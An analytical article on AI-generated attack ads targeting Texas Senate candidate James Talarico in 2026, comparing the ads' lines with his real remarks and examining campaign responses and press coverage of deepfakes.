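The group's AI ads had gained roughly 1.4 million impressions on Facebook by 22 June. Tuquero took the figure from the Meta Ad Library, a public database of advertising on Facebook and Instagram. An impression is one appearance of an ad on one screen, however brief, so a person who scrolls past an ad five times adds five impressions. The number of people the ads reached on Facebook is therefore probably well below 1.4 million. The figure also doesn't show whether those people were going to vote or what they thought of Talarico afterwards.

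Even if each impression came from a different Texan, that would be under 5 per cent of the state's 31 million people. But the figure leaves out television, X and the news reports that showed the dress ad. Tuquero writes that people had viewed the dress ad online "millions of times", so Facebook can account for only part of its audience.

The purchase was also small compared with other spending on AI ads. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) had identified at least 164 AI-generated or AI-enhanced political ads nationwide by 4 September, up from 33 in May, with just under $80 million spent on them. The dress ad accounted for at most slightly more than 1 per cent of that spending. It became famous because of its image and the press coverage, which helped a group with little money left. Adrian Shelley, the Texas director of Public Citizen, told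 PolitiFact that before AI "these sorts of falsehoods would require a full movie studio", and that few candidates would have gone to the trouble.

### The "Daisy" surgeon ad

The original "Daisy" is a commercial for President Lyndon Johnson's 1964 campaign against Barry Goldwater. A little girl in a field picks the petals off a flower, and a countdown to a nuclear explosion follows. The commercial ran only once as a paid ad, on NBC on 7 September 1964, and juxtaposes the two scenes without explanation, according to The Living Room Candidate, an archive of presidential campaign commercials. It doesn't show or mention Goldwater, and Johnson's campaign relied on viewers to think of him themselves.

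The remake was out by 9 August 2026. It begins with a girl plucking petals in a grassy field, then cuts to the same girl in a hospital bed with an oxygen mask over her face. A doctor tells her to "keep counting", and the camera reveals that the doctor is an AI-generated Talarico. A narrator says, "The trans industry preys on confused children." In the 1964 original, the girl's counting gave way to a missile countdown, whereas in the remake it becomes the counting that patients do while an anaesthetic takes effect.

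The sponsor was the American Principles Project, a right-wing advocacy group that had spent years urging Republicans to campaign on transgender issues. Its president, Terry Schilling, saw the 2024 election as a vindication, calling it the moment "when the dam broke" in The Texas Tribune's *How “wildly successful” anti-trans ads fired up Texas voters for Republicans* (2024). Raw Story's *‘Jail time’ calls surge as 'insane' right-wing AI attack ad airs* (2026) says that the group put the ad out "on behalf of" Paxton and quotes a Mother Jones article that treats it as an attack by Paxton's campaign. The ad would not count as independent under federal law if the campaign had helped to make it, but "on behalf of" probably means only that the ad supports him.

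The ad's reach is harder to establish than that of the June ads, for which there is a count of Facebook impressions. According to Raw Story's headline, the ad was airing in Texas. The reactions quoted in the article come from people who follow politics for a living, so they don't show how many ordinary voters saw it. One of them, a Washington journalist, thought people should be jailed for using an AI version of a candidate in an ad. Max Flugrath, the Democratic strategist who had analysed the NRSC video, called the ad "absolutely insane" and a sign of desperation.

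Sophie Hurwitz of Mother Jones doubted that it would work on those who did. She argued that the original succeeded because it made people afraid, and that later imitations had not. Bob Dole's campaign made a version about teenage drug use in 1996 and he lost, but this is thin evidence because he had many other reasons for losing. The sponsor itself soon became more cautious about the theme. *Transphobia Isn’t Winning Votes. But It Is Making Our Lives Much Worse* (Branstetter, 2026) describes a memo that the American Principles Project sent to Republican candidates in September. The group maintained that such ads could still move persuadable voters, but warned that they "may not be sufficient" without a compelling message on the economy.

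The surgeon ad misrepresents Talarico's views more than the dress ad does. When it came out, he had been on record for two months as opposing the operation it shows him about to perform. The girl in the ad is also very young. According to PolitiFact, surgery of this kind is exceedingly rare among minors, and no medical guidelines support it for young children.

### Satire or a false claim

Citizens for Sanity did not answer PolitiFact's questions, so the case for the dress ad as satire comes from others. *AI Talarico belts out trans anthem in dress* (2026), from the conservative site The Daily BS, treats it as political theatre and a parody of "the left's gender politics". Griffing also called the lyrics satire. On this view, the ad is like a newspaper cartoon because nobody thinks a Senate candidate put on an apron and sang about moustaches, and the wobbling head and wrong tune make the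 fakery even plainer. Common Dreams, which detested the ad, agreed that it was unlikely to fool most voters.

This defence is convincing about the scene itself, but a viewer can recognise the performance as fake and still come away with a false belief about Talarico's policies. Satire exaggerates, and viewers need to know roughly what the truth is to correct for the exaggeration. In June, many Texans knew little about Talarico. A viewer who hears "changing the gender of all your offspring" will discount "all" and may reasonably conclude that he wants surgery for some children, which is also wrong. Judging by Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, knowing that the video is fake may not prevent this, though people may find it easier to dismiss a singing politician than a realistic confession.

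The song format also makes the dress ad's claim harder to correct, because the sponsor doesn't have to defend the lyrics as a factual statement and can tell anyone who objects that they missed the joke. Texas PAC, a super PAC that Senate Republican leaders had created, ran an ad in September that stated directly that Talarico "supported using taxpayer dollars for sex change surgeries on young children", and PolitiFact rated the claim False. In an article on the June ads, Tuquero wrote that the dress ad is inaccurate about Talarico's position but gave it no such rating.

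The Texas PAC ad also shows that the false claim depends little on deepfakes, since a sponsor can state it in a single sentence. By October Talarico was paying for an ad in which he says, "No, I don't support sex change surgeries for kids" (Shuham, 2026, *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*). His campaign evidently thought the idea had spread. But by then Texas PAC had spent over $30 million on attacks on transgender issues, mostly on broadcast television, and those attacks are a more likely cause of the spread than a 15-second song in June.

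Some conservatives also objected. Frank DeVito, senior counsel at the right-wing Napa Legal Institute, called Talarico "awful" but said it was "not good" to use AI to show an opponent doing what he had not done. That objection would apply even to a deepfake that deceived nobody. It seems too strict for the dress ad, which an impressionist could have performed to much the same effect. An AI label at the start, like the one on the Massie ad, would have addressed most of the concern about using AI, but not any objection to the lyrics.

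The surgeon ad has a much weaker claim to be satire. Its makers copied a commercial meant to frighten people, and it has no joke or absurd costume to show viewers that it isn't entirely serious. Viewers will know that Talarico is a politician, not a doctor, so the obvious reading is that he would allow surgeons to do this to children, which is false.

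## September 2026: Paxton's "King James" ad

From March to August, the best-known AI videos of Talarico came from the NRSC and outside groups. In September, Paxton's campaign released its own, "King James", and Paxton appeared in it to give his approval. The ad takes real remarks by Talarico about God, sex and Christianity, at least three of them from 2021, changes some of the words, and combines them into a parody of the Bible.

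### What happens in the ad

The title plays on Talarico's first name and the King James Version, the 1611 English translation of the Bible that many American Protestants still use. The ad was out by 8 September, the day after Labor Day, when the conservative site WorldNetDaily covered it in *‘Twisted’: Watch King James Bible become ‘King James Talarico Bible’* (Kovacs, 2026). *Paxton Points to Talarico's Own Claims about God, Jesus* (Giatti, 2026) reported the same day that Paxton's campaign had paid for the ad and that it accused Talarico of using Christianity as a political weapon. According to the San Antonio Current, the campaign timed the release to coincide with the Republican Midterm Convention in Dallas. The election was eight weeks away, so the 30-day ban did not yet apply. Of three recent polls that The Advocate listed, two had Talarico ahead, by three and five points, and one had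 Paxton ahead by one.

In the ad, the AI Talarico rewrites the Bible and reads his version aloud. In his version of the Genesis creation story, God makes genders instead of light. He then replaces John 3:16's promise of eternal life to everyone who believes in Jesus with a line about feminism, and goes on to talk about his own faith. A narrator calls Talarico "wrong for Texas", the AI Talarico adds that America is not a Christian nation, and the narrator continues, "And wrong for America too." Paxton then appears on screen and says he approved the message. In the script that Blaze Media printed, the part before Paxton's approval has about 75 words and would take roughly half a minute to say.

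Paxton's appearance suggests his campaign made the ad with television in mind, because online ads do not need a candidate's spoken approval. The campaign posted it on X, and a copy was on YouTube. A week after the release, Gore (2026) wrote in *Paxton's AI-Heavy Ad Leaves Out Context of Talarico Remarks About Christianity*, for the fact-checking site FactCheck.org, that Paxton "is running" the ad, which could mean on television, online or both. None of this proves it aired on television in September.

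It is also unclear whether the ad had an AI label. The Advocate and the San Antonio Current criticised the campaign's use of AI without mentioning a label. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*, which calls the ad "realistic", does not mention one either. But reporters could have overlooked a label as faint as the one on the NRSC's March video, so this is only weak evidence that the ad had none.

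### The lines and the record

Pat Gray, who hosts a show on Blaze Media's streaming service, said the ad's lines are "all things that James Talarico has actually said", then added, "Just not right after each other." The table shows how far that is true, using the script as Blaze Media printed it. "Quoted" means the words are Talarico's apart from trivial changes, "reworded" means the ad altered a real remark, and "invented" means he is not known to have said anything of the kind.

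| What the AI Talarico says | What the record shows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "In the beginning, God was nonbinary" | He said "God is nonbinary" on the floor of the Texas House in 2021 | Reworded to sound like Genesis |
| "and he wasn't a Christian" | Giatti's headline gives the claim as "God is not a Christian" | Probably reworded |
| "And God said, 'Let there be six genders.' And there were" | He told a House committee in April 2021 that modern science recognises six biological sexes | Reworded ("genders" for "sexes"); God's command is invented |
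| "Then God so loved the world that He gave us His only Son" | A slightly altered line from John 3:16 | Invented as a remark by Talarico |
| "who was a radical feminist" | Gray attributes it to him; the occasion is uncertain | Probably quoted |
| "and never asked people to worship Him" | Gray attributes it to him; the occasion is uncertain | Unconfirmed |
| "Look, I always think of myself as a Christian who hates Christianity" | He said this on a podcast in March 2021 | Quoted, apart from "Look" |
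| "America is not a Christian nation" | Gray attributes it to him, and it fits his support for separating church and state | Unconfirmed |

Gray is therefore only partly right about the script. Talarico is not known to have said that God created six genders, and he did not say it in the debate the line comes from.

### "God is nonbinary"

Talarico made this remark in a speech against House Bill 25, which required public school students to play on sports teams that match their biological sex. The Texas Tribune reported that he accused his Republican colleagues of twisting scripture to "justify hurting children". *NOTE TO TALARICO* (O'Neil, 2026) quotes his argument that the first two lines of Genesis use two Hebrew nouns for God, a masculine one for divinity and a feminine one for spirit. Talarico concluded that God is "both masculine and feminine, and everything in between", and that there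 is nothing wrong with trans children, because God made them in his own image.

Jewish and Christian theologians have traditionally taught that God has no body and therefore no sex, although the Bible usually calls God "he". The Catholic Church, for example, teaches that God is neither man nor woman. *You’re wrong, Ken Paxton*, an opinion piece in the Jewish publication The Forward, accuses Paxton of insulting millions of Jews and Christians by mocking "basic theology". The Advocate places Talarico's view within mainline Protestantism, the older and generally more liberal group of denominations that includes his church.

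Talarico has defended the remark in similar terms. In a clip transcribed in Grabien's *James Talarico Defends His Remarks, ‘God Is Non-Binary’*, he conceded that it was "a little provocative" but said that most Christians would agree that God is beyond gender. He cited the apostle Paul, who wrote to the Galatians that in Christ there is neither male nor female, and said that anyone with a problem should take it up with Paul.

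His evidence is weaker than his conclusion. Every Hebrew noun is either masculine or feminine, so the grammar of Genesis reveals little about God. Paul was writing about the unity of believers. "Nonbinary" is also a modern word for people who are neither exclusively men nor exclusively women, and theologians usually mean something different when they say that God has no sex. Many Christians who accept the traditional doctrine could still object to the word.

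Conservative critics objected mainly to how Talarico used the idea. O'Neil argued in the conservative Daily Signal that anyone who claims God's support for "transgender ideology" should think twice before rejecting God's "preferred pronoun". The columnist Rich Lowry, in *Talarico’s nonbinary campaign* (Altoona Mirror, 2026), accused Talarico of having tried to make the Bible "a tool of radical gender ideology" and of now trying to clean up statements that had become a liability. Lowry had a point about the change, since "beyond gender" is milder than "both masculine and feminine, and everything in between" and leaves out the claim about trans children that Talarico had introduced the idea to support.

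### "Six genders"

The number comes from an April 2021 committee debate on an earlier version of the same sports bill, which would have assigned pupils to teams by the sex on their birth certificates. Talarico asked the bill's author, Republican representative Cole Hefner, how it would affect intersex children, whose bodies do not fit the usual definition of male or female. Talarico said that modern science recognises more than two biological sexes and that "in fact, there are six, which, honestly, Representative Hefner, surprised me, too". He then listed chromosome variations and concluded that sex is "a spectrum" and can be "very ambiguous".

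Most women have two X chromosomes, and most men have an X and a Y. Some people have a single X, and others have an extra chromosome, as in XXY or XYY. Someone who counts several of these patterns as separate sexes can get a total of six. But doctors generally classify people with a single X as female and those with XXY as male, and biologists commonly define sex by whether a body develops to produce eggs or sperm. That definition gives two sexes, though some people are hard to classify.

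Critics therefore had good reason to dispute the number. Brandon Gill, a Republican congressman from Texas, said he couldn't wait to hear Talarico explain "the other four" to voters. But Talarico's question to Hefner did not depend on the number, because a bill that sorts every child into one of two groups has to account for children who do not clearly belong to either, however many sexes biologists count.

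The ad replaces "sexes" in Talarico's remark with "genders", a word people often use for identity and social roles, so a claim about chromosomes sounds like one about how people see themselves. It also depicts God as creating the six genders, whereas Talarico had attributed the number to science.

Paxton knew the original wording. After winning the runoff in May, he said that Talarico thinks there are "actually six biological sexes", PolitiFact reported. But Grabien transcribed one clip in which he says "six sexes" and another in which he says "six genders". Many Republicans had also replaced "sexes" with "genders" by September, so the error in the ad may have been careless rather than deliberate. But the campaign was writing a script for Talarico to speak and could easily have used his own word.

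### "A Christian who hates Christianity"

This is the most accurate line in the ad. Talarico said it in March 2021 on the podcast *Activist Theology*. Emmons's *James Talarico says he 'hates Christianity' in interview with 'transqueer' theologian* identifies the hosts as Roberto Che Espinoza, a theologian and trans man, and the Reverend Anna Golladay. The Republican National Committee's research account circulated the recording in June 2026. Blaze Media's *Yet another bewildering anti-Christian statement from James Talarico has been unearthed* (2026) notes that he ended the sentence with "right?" and laughed.

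He then said he was always drawn back to the faith because he found nothing in any political philosophy or economic theory "as truly radical or revolutionary as the teachings of that barefoot Rabbi". Media Bias Fact Check's *Did James Talarico say he is “a Christian who hates Christianity”?* (2026) summarises a fact check that rated the quotation true but found that people who shared it often left out the context. The conversation was about progressive politics and systemic problems within institutions, and he seems to have meant that he hated much of what the religion had become and loved what Jesus taught.

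The ad quotes Talarico more faithfully than Paxton did on the campaign trail. In August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Paxton had told supporters Talarico said, "I'm a Christian, but I hate Christianity." Paxton's version turns Talarico's wry description of himself into a flat declaration. "How many Christians do you know have said that?" Paxton asked. "I've never met one."

Many believers would dislike the remark even with the explanation, and other parts of the interview gave them more to object to. The Washington Times (2026), in an AI-assisted article, reports that Talarico called Jesus a socialist and praised his own minister, Jim Rigby, as a "true white traitor". He also said that Christianity could be powerful in American politics because so many of his opponents shared the tradition. This could just mean that he and conservatives share a moral language. But someone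 who suspects him of using religion for political ends could reasonably cite the comment, which supports that accusation better than anything in the ad.

Talarico's spokesman, JT Ennis, told The Washington Times that a seminarian who had devoted his life to the teachings of Jesus obviously did not hate Christianity. On 25 June, Paxton said on Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick's podcast that Talarico's views were "literally the opposite of Christianity", Baptist News Global reported.

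### The lines that are harder to trace

Citizens for Sanity had already used the phrase "radical feminist" in its June street-preacher ad, in a line that also mentioned Talarico's whiteness and masculinity. The real Talarico said on *Activist Theology* that his "whiteness" and "masculinity" limited his imagination. The phrase may come from the same interview, but this is a guess, and it is uncertain when he said it, to whom, and how he explained it.

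That makes it hard to judge how badly the ad distorts the phrase. Liberal Christians often argue that Jesus treated women with unusual respect for his time, and "radical feminist" could be a provocative way of saying so. The ad substitutes the phrase for the promise of eternal life in John 3:16, implying that Talarico thinks God sent Jesus to preach feminism.

Conservative critics worried about what the line that God "wasn't a Christian" implies for other faiths, though taken literally it is hardly controversial, since Christians are people who follow Christ. When Ezra Klein of The New York Times asked Talarico whether Christianity was truer than other religions, Talarico said that it "points to the truth" and that "other religions of love" do too. A Washington Examiner commentary quoted this answer and called it astonishing from someone who professes to love the words of Jesus, because in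 John 14:6 Jesus says that no one comes to the Father except through him. For Christians who believe that salvation depends on faith in Christ, this matters much more than the pronouns.

"America is not a Christian nation" is a claim about government. Talarico supports the separation of church and state and rejects Christian nationalism, the belief that the United States is a Christian country and that its laws should reflect this. Many devout Christians agree with him. The ad inserts the line partway through the narrator's verdict, just before "And wrong for America too", so it sounds like an insult to the country.

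### What joining the remarks adds

In 2021 Talarico made these remarks in at least three settings: to a committee, to the full House and to two podcast hosts, answering a different question each time. The ad removes the questions and dates and combines the remarks into one speech that appears to be current. It does not mention that Talarico had spent months explaining them.

More seriously, the biblical parody shows Talarico discarding the Bible's text and writing his own. In the House, he argued from the text of Genesis, however badly, and treated it as an authority. Lowry had accused him of bending the Bible to fit his politics, but in a column, where readers could see that it was a critic's opinion. "King James" makes much the same accusation by having Talarico appear to confess to it.

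It also changes how the real quotation sounds. On the podcast, "a Christian who hates Christianity" led into praise for Jesus. In the ad, it comes right after he defaces two of the best-known verses in the Bible, which makes "hates" seem sincere.

The opening lines are obviously a parody and are unlikely to make viewers think Talarico has really published his own Bible. But when the figure starts talking about himself, he uses Talarico's real words in the same voice, and nothing in the script marks the change. Some viewers will take the invented parts as genuine, and others may dismiss the genuine quotation as fake, which would do little to help Paxton. Sarah Kreps, the Cornell researcher who had commented on the NRSC's AI label in March, told Axios that Paxton would probably have done better "just letting the quotes speak for themselves".

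### Why the campaign did not use real footage

The Advocate asked Paxton's campaign why it had manufactured footage of Talarico instead of using authentic video with his words in context. The campaign did not respond.

Paxton's campaign had used real footage before. The Dallas Observer examined an earlier commercial that contained six genuine clips of Talarico, including his remark about loving "the trans children", again without his reason for it. A version of "King James" made entirely from old clips might still have been unfair, but it would have limited the campaign to words he had said, and no clip shows him saying that God created six genders.

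Speaking to The Daily Wire about a different commercial, which called Talarico a "hypocrite", the campaign had said it wanted to counter his effort to moderate his image. Other conservatives made the same complaint. The Washington Examiner's *James Talarico’s problematic ‘God is nonbinary’ timeline* (2026) said that he "looks and speaks like a youth pastor" but had views and a voting record that would suit the Seattle City Council. This is a legitimate subject for an ad, because voters may want to know whether a candidate has changed his mind or only his tone. But that is also a reason to quote his old remarks accurately and date them, which the ad does not do.

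Fact-checkers and reporters differed somewhat on how far the ad departs from the record. Gore's summary for FactCheck.org, the most generous to the ad, describes the figure as "repeating several statements the real Talarico made" and criticises the ad for omitting the context of some of them. Axios and The Advocate also point out that the campaign altered some of the wording. The "six genders" line, for example, would be an inaccurate quotation even with its context restored.

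Ennis told the San Antonio Current that Paxton and his backers were using deepfakes "to literally put words in James' mouth". This is true of the performance and the rewritten scripture, but misleading about the line on hating Christianity, which Talarico did say.

### Patrick's Labor Day ad and Sovey's football video

Another Republican, Lieutenant Governor Patrick, also posted an AI ad against Talarico on his social media accounts over the Labor Day weekend. Asch (2026) covered both ads for Texas public radio in *Ken Paxton put out an AI-generated attack ad*.

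Patrick had attacked Talarico's religion much more harshly than Paxton's ad did. At a party convention in June, he said that Talarico was campaigning "against God" and was "going to Hell, for sure" if he kept it up, according to The Texas Tribune. Talarico replied on social media, "Love feels like blasphemy when you worship power." The Labor Day ad mocked Democrats as people who would spoil a football game and did not address religion.

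Its main target was Vikki Goodwin, Patrick's Democratic challenger. The San Antonio Current describes an AI-generated Goodwin at a University of Texas game, proposing taxes on soda, brisket and happiness, along with a "nostalgia surcharge". When the crowd chants "Texas", she complains that they should be chanting "taxes". Gina Hinojosa, the Democratic candidate for governor, then appears at Texas Tech and demands a permit for the finger guns that fans make. The AI Talarico eats tofu while watching Texas A&M play and objects that "12th Man", A&M's name for its supporters, is gendered.

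The tofu refers to a claim Republicans had made since the spring that Talarico was a vegan. Trump said so in May, and Paxton called him "Tofu Talarico". PolitiFact found that the public evidence did not support the claim, and Talarico has denied it. The joke about the 12th Man exaggerates his use of inclusive language, such as "neighbors with a uterus".

The ad is closer to a comedy sketch than "King James" is. Nobody will believe in a happiness tax, and the later jokes help show that the earlier ones are not serious either. The soda tax is less clear, since some American cities do tax soda and a viewer could think the proposal is real. Goodwin told the San Antonio Current that such ads made it hard to tell fact from fiction and showed the desperation of Patrick's campaign. She said she did not need negative AI ads of her own because there was already plenty of information about Patrick.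 Her Democratic colleagues had alerted the University of Texas at Austin that he had used its brand and likeness without written consent.

The San Antonio Current suggested that Patrick was inconsistent, because in 2024 he had asked the legislature to tackle deepfakes that simulate child pornography. But wanting to ban those is consistent with allowing political parody, which does a different and much smaller kind of harm. It matters more whether viewers can tell that a particular ad is a parody.

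Football was also the subject of a satirical AI video by Sovey, a maker of conservative political parodies. Squire (2026) shared the video in *Tight Race, Tight Pants* on the conservative site Twitchy on 29 September, under a headline warning that a Talarico victory could "obliterate" the "state religion of Texas". Like Patrick's ad, the video treated Talarico as someone who does not belong in Texas, and its premise was so absurd that few viewers would mistake it for one of his policies.

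## October 2026: Talarico's answer and the press coverage

In June, Talarico's campaign had to decide whether to answer the dress ad. *The Era of Deepfakes Is Giving Democrats Heartache* (Egan and Stein, 2026) describes the risks of each choice. If the campaign condemned the ad or threatened to sue, this could draw more attention to the ad, a problem known as the Streisand effect. If it stayed silent, voters might believe the ad without hearing a reply.

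Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios that people who see a public figure do something bad may keep the negative feeling even when they know the video is synthetic. Silence is therefore risky for Talarico, but so is showing the footage of the singing figure again in a response. Zelly Martin, who teaches communication at the University of Tampa, told Tuquero that candidates will have to spend more time answering false narratives when they should be getting their own message out.

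Talarico had good reason to say little in June. Citizens for Sanity had spent only six figures on its ad, so a reply on statewide television could have shown the song to more people than the group could afford to reach.

### From statements to paid ads

For months, Talarico mostly left it to his spokesman, JT Ennis, to respond to the AI videos, and Ennis answered reporters in a sentence or two. After the NRSC's March video, Ennis sent a text message accusing the Republican candidates of making deepfakes to mislead Texans. The rest of the message was "we are uniting the people of Texas to win in November", according to the copy of Dale's report carried by the California television station KEYT.

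When MS NOW asked Talarico about transgender issues that month, he complained that journalists kept asking about them instead of the cost of housing or prescription drugs. "The only minority destroying this country is the billionaires," he said. The Advocate (2026) quoted this reply in its article on the dress ad.

Talarico began the general election campaign on the same theme. On 27 May, its first full day and the third anniversary of Paxton's impeachment, he opened in Houston a five-stop tour called "The People vs. Ken Paxton". The Texas Tribune (2026) described a speech about service, which Talarico contrasted with what he portrayed as Paxton's corruption on behalf of billionaire donors.

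His paid ads did not address the AI videos either. In the ad his campaign released around 22 June, when most of the Citizens for Sanity videos were still online, he takes credit for capping the cost of insulin, cutting taxes for small businesses and passing a large property tax cut. The conservative site Townhall (2026) quoted a Paxton spokesperson who called the ad "the latest chapter in James Talarico's never-ending saga of lies".

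Talarico's first negative television ad, "Most Corrupt", came out at the end of August as part of a purchase worth at least $10 million. He had therefore chosen his main accusation against Paxton about ten days before "King James" appeared. The Texas Tribune compared the timing with earlier Democratic Senate campaigns in Texas. Colin Allred attacked Ted Cruz in February 2024, before the primary, while Beto O'Rourke waited until mid-October 2018.

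After "King James", Talarico himself responded in an interview with Ed O'Keefe, which CBS News reported in *James Talarico says Ken Paxton is "lying to the people of Texas"* (2026). He accused Paxton of using AI to put "words in my mouth" and promised not to use AI in his own political advertising, saying, "Every ad that we put out is made by human beings."

The accusation was only partly fair, because Talarico had made some of the remarks in the ad. He had defended several of them elsewhere, but a viewer who heard only the accusation could conclude that Paxton had invented the whole speech. Nate Persily, who co-directs Stanford Law School's AI initiative, told Axios he was less worried that AI would fool people than that bad actors would dismiss real recordings as deepfakes.

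### The October ads

By 2 October, Talarico had released an ad responding to the attacks. In it, he walks among television sets playing the attack ads, denies specific claims and says he doesn't need AI because "the truth about Ken Paxton is bad enough". Raw America (2026), a left-leaning Substack account, shared the ad that day and asked its followers to spread it. Shuham quoted a Talarico ad in October, probably the same one, in which he says, "No, I don't support sex change surgeries for kids".

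That denial addresses the policy claim behind the attacks, which viewers were more likely to believe than the scene of a song in a meadow. It matches what Talarico had said since June but leaves out hormone treatment.

The ad only partly follows the advice Democrats received after the NRSC video. In The Bulwark, Flugrath had recommended an approach from the psychologist Drew Westen, who tells Democrats facing emotional attacks to skip the fact-check and "counterpunch with character". Talarico corrected the claims first and then attacked Paxton's character. The line about AI connects the correction to the attack by giving viewers a reason to distrust Paxton even if they can't remember which claim was false.

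Talarico's reply repeated the attacks by showing them on the television sets. Repeating an attack could spread it to people who hadn't seen it, which was the danger in answering the dress ad in June. That risk was much smaller by October, because after Texas PAC's television campaign, many of the people who saw the reply had probably already seen an attack.

It is unclear how many people saw the reply. Raw America's post had 591 likes about three hours after posting, but the likes came from followers of a partisan account, who may not have lived in Texas. Shuham's report shows that Talarico was paying to run an ad containing the denial, but not how many viewers it reached.

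On 12 October, Talarico (2026) posted another ad on Substack, about data centers, the facilities that run AI and other online services. He wrote that data centers "bankroll Paxton" and get tax breaks while Texans are "stuck with the bill". The post gives no figures for the donations. It ends with a note in brackets, "This ad was made by humans — not AI".

The note made the September promise a selling point, in an ad on a subject where the AI industry was already unpopular. In September, the Cornell researcher Sarah Kreps had told Axios that distrust of AI was the one thing on which left and right seemed to agree, and that Paxton was in danger of "conflating himself with all this AI backlash". Talarico's ad encouraged voters to connect Paxton with that backlash. They could see him both as a politician who took the industry's money and as one who used its products to fake his opponent's voice.

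### Why Republicans used AI and most Democrats avoided it

Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist who promotes AI, said in *As Republicans embrace AI in campaigning, Democrats bet on a backlash* (Weigel, 2026) that his party had an advantage because it was willing to take risks. "There's no prize for running an artisanal campaign," he said. Six months later, Talarico was advertising his campaign as more or less artisanal.

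Joanna Rodriguez of the NRSC told Weigel that AI could save an experienced operative "thousands of dollars and hours, if not days, of work". The time probably matters more than the money. Political Wire's *The AI Attack-Ad Nightmare Is Coming True* (2026) cites a Wesleyan Media Project count of 220 AI-generated ads through 11 October, mostly from Republicans, with $137 million spent on them. That averages about $620,000 per ad, so saving a few thousand dollars on production makes little difference to an ad with a large television budget. The saving matters more for a video that a committee posts online, such as the NRSC's reading of Talarico's posts.

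AI also supplied footage where none existed. Schumer had not made his remark about the shutdown on camera, and Talarico had only typed his posts. In North Carolina, the NRSC went further and invented a scene, showing the Democratic Senate candidate Roy Cooper outside a women's bathroom with a purple-haired, bearded man. The AI label was another joke: "AI Slop, obviously Roy Cooper has much tinier hands." According to Weigel, the backlash to the Schumer video was brief, and Democrats eventually stopped complaining about such ads.

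Tuquero cites a November 2025 study by the Center for Democracy & Technology, which found that political actors hesitated to use generative AI because they feared a bad reaction from the press and the public. Isabel Linzer, a policy analyst at the centre, told her that Trump's use of AI images had since become "a really normalizing force".

Republicans also had some reason to think the ads worked. Strategists and experts told Reuters in the spring that the ads appeared effective, and the article cites a 2025 study in which people struggled to identify deepfakes and changed their opinions after watching them. This is not evidence about votes, and *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported in September that it was still unclear whether AI ads would turn out voters.

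Democrats had reasons besides honesty for holding back on AI. Weigel found that they worried about visual artists and camera crews losing work, and that AI imagery annoyed progressives much more than conservatives. A candidate who criticised data centers or job losses could also look hypocritical for using AI even to clean up a photograph. Party staff did use AI behind the scenes. The Democratic National Committee had approved Google's Gemini, but not its competitors, for work such as data analysis and coding.

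Talarico risked looking like a hypocrite when he made his promise. He could also keep it only for his own campaign, since a candidate does not control independent groups. That spring, for example, the New Leadership PAC supported Allred in his race for a US House seat in Texas and made AI images of his Democratic opponent, Julie Johnson, with Trump and the Trump official Kristi Noem. Allred's campaign had to distance itself from the images.

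Johnson told Weigel that she disliked AI ads with her face in them but did not have "a huge problem" with them, since the person shown was her. She objected to the images of her with Trump and Noem because no such meeting had taken place. By that test, the surgeon ad about Talarico is much worse than the NRSC ad that used a reading of real posts.

Some Democrats thought their party was too squeamish about using AI. Julian Mulvey, an ad maker whose firm has worked for Zohran Mamdani, argued that Democrats shouldn't refuse AI because it offered so many ways to tell a story visually. But he approved of California's rules, which he described as requiring rigorous disclaimers and forbidding campaigns from putting words in opponents' mouths. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, already often used AI images to parody Trump, and in Texas Jasmine Crockett had used AI in her primary campaign.

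House Democrats also wanted new rules. Axios' *Democrats eye 2027 crackdown on AI in election ads* (2026) reported in May that they would push legislation in 2027 if they won the House, too late to help a candidate in 2026. Meanwhile, the party was relying on voters to punish the sponsors. According to the headline of Shuham's October article, Democrats were betting that "King James" would backfire.

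### How the press showed the ads

Journalists faced a problem similar to the Talarico campaign's, because explaining a fake video usually means describing it, and showing it exposes more people to it. Outlets as different as PolitiFact and the conservative site The Daily BS (2026) told readers that the Talarico figure was AI-generated. They differed more over how much of the video to reproduce and whether it represented his views fairly.

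| Coverage | Ad | What the audience saw | How it described the AI | How it treated the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuquero for PolitiFact | Citizens for Sanity's June ads | Screenshots | Lifelike, but showing events that "were not real" | Compared them with his interviews and positions |
| Asch for Texas public radio | "King James" | A photograph of Paxton with the article | "AI-generated attack ad" | Presented the ad as part of a growing practice |
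| The Advocate | "King James" | A photograph of the real Talarico, then the ad itself | "Literally fake" in the headline, "fake" again above the video | Traced several lines to his real remarks |
| Blaze Media | "King James" | The script in print | "AI-generated" | "Own words" in the headline, "fictional monologue" in the summary |
| The Daily BS | Dress ad | The lyrics in print | "AI-generated character" | Mockery of progressive messaging |

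The fact-checkers did the most to help readers work out what Talarico had really said. For his remark about loving "the trans children", Tuquero printed the question, the date and his whole answer, and named the podcast so readers could look it up. She also used still images to show what the ads looked like without replaying the voice or the song.

This work was slow, however. Tuquero's article came out 13 days after the Daily Caller first reported the dress ad. Gore's FactCheck.org article on "King James" came out a week after the ad appeared and has an estimated reading time of ten minutes, while the monologue takes about half a minute. Few people who came across the ad by accident would have read that much about it.

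Texas newsrooms paid more attention to the political argument behind the ads. One Texas Tribune article divided its discussion of each remark into what Talarico had said, what Republicans were saying about it, and the context. Under "God is nonbinary", it quoted Ronny Jackson, a Republican congressman from Texas, who called the statement more "bizarre" than anything O'Rourke had said. Talarico had said those words, and the article described the speech they came from, so readers could judge for themselves whether the explanation made the remark any better.

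The Dallas Observer similarly gave a verdict on each of the genuine clips in Paxton's commercial. Such checks matter because genuine clips can also mislead people about a remark, and a newsroom that looked only for deepfakes would have passed the commercial as authentic.

LGBTQ outlets were more openly on Talarico's side. The Advocate called "King James" an attempt to "frighten Texas voters" and drew on reporting by The Texas Observer, the LGBTQ magazine Them and the fact-checking site Snopes to explain some of the ad's lines. It then embedded the whole ad under the words "Watch the fake AI-generated ad below." The warning was clear, and readers could check the description against the video. But given Clark and Lewandowsky's findings on warnings, the embedded video may still have done Talarico some harm.

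Talarico's campaign did not respond to The Advocate's request for comment, although he discussed the ad with CBS News that week. The magazine's article praised his "real support for LGBTQ+ equality", while his campaign was trying to talk about corruption and the cost of living. That difference in focus may explain why the campaign did not respond, but there could be other reasons.

The progressive site Common Dreams also defended him. Its article on the dress ad reproduced the Republican National Committee's two-line version of the "trans children" exchange and called it dishonest. That misleading quotation had been circulating for months without the use of AI.

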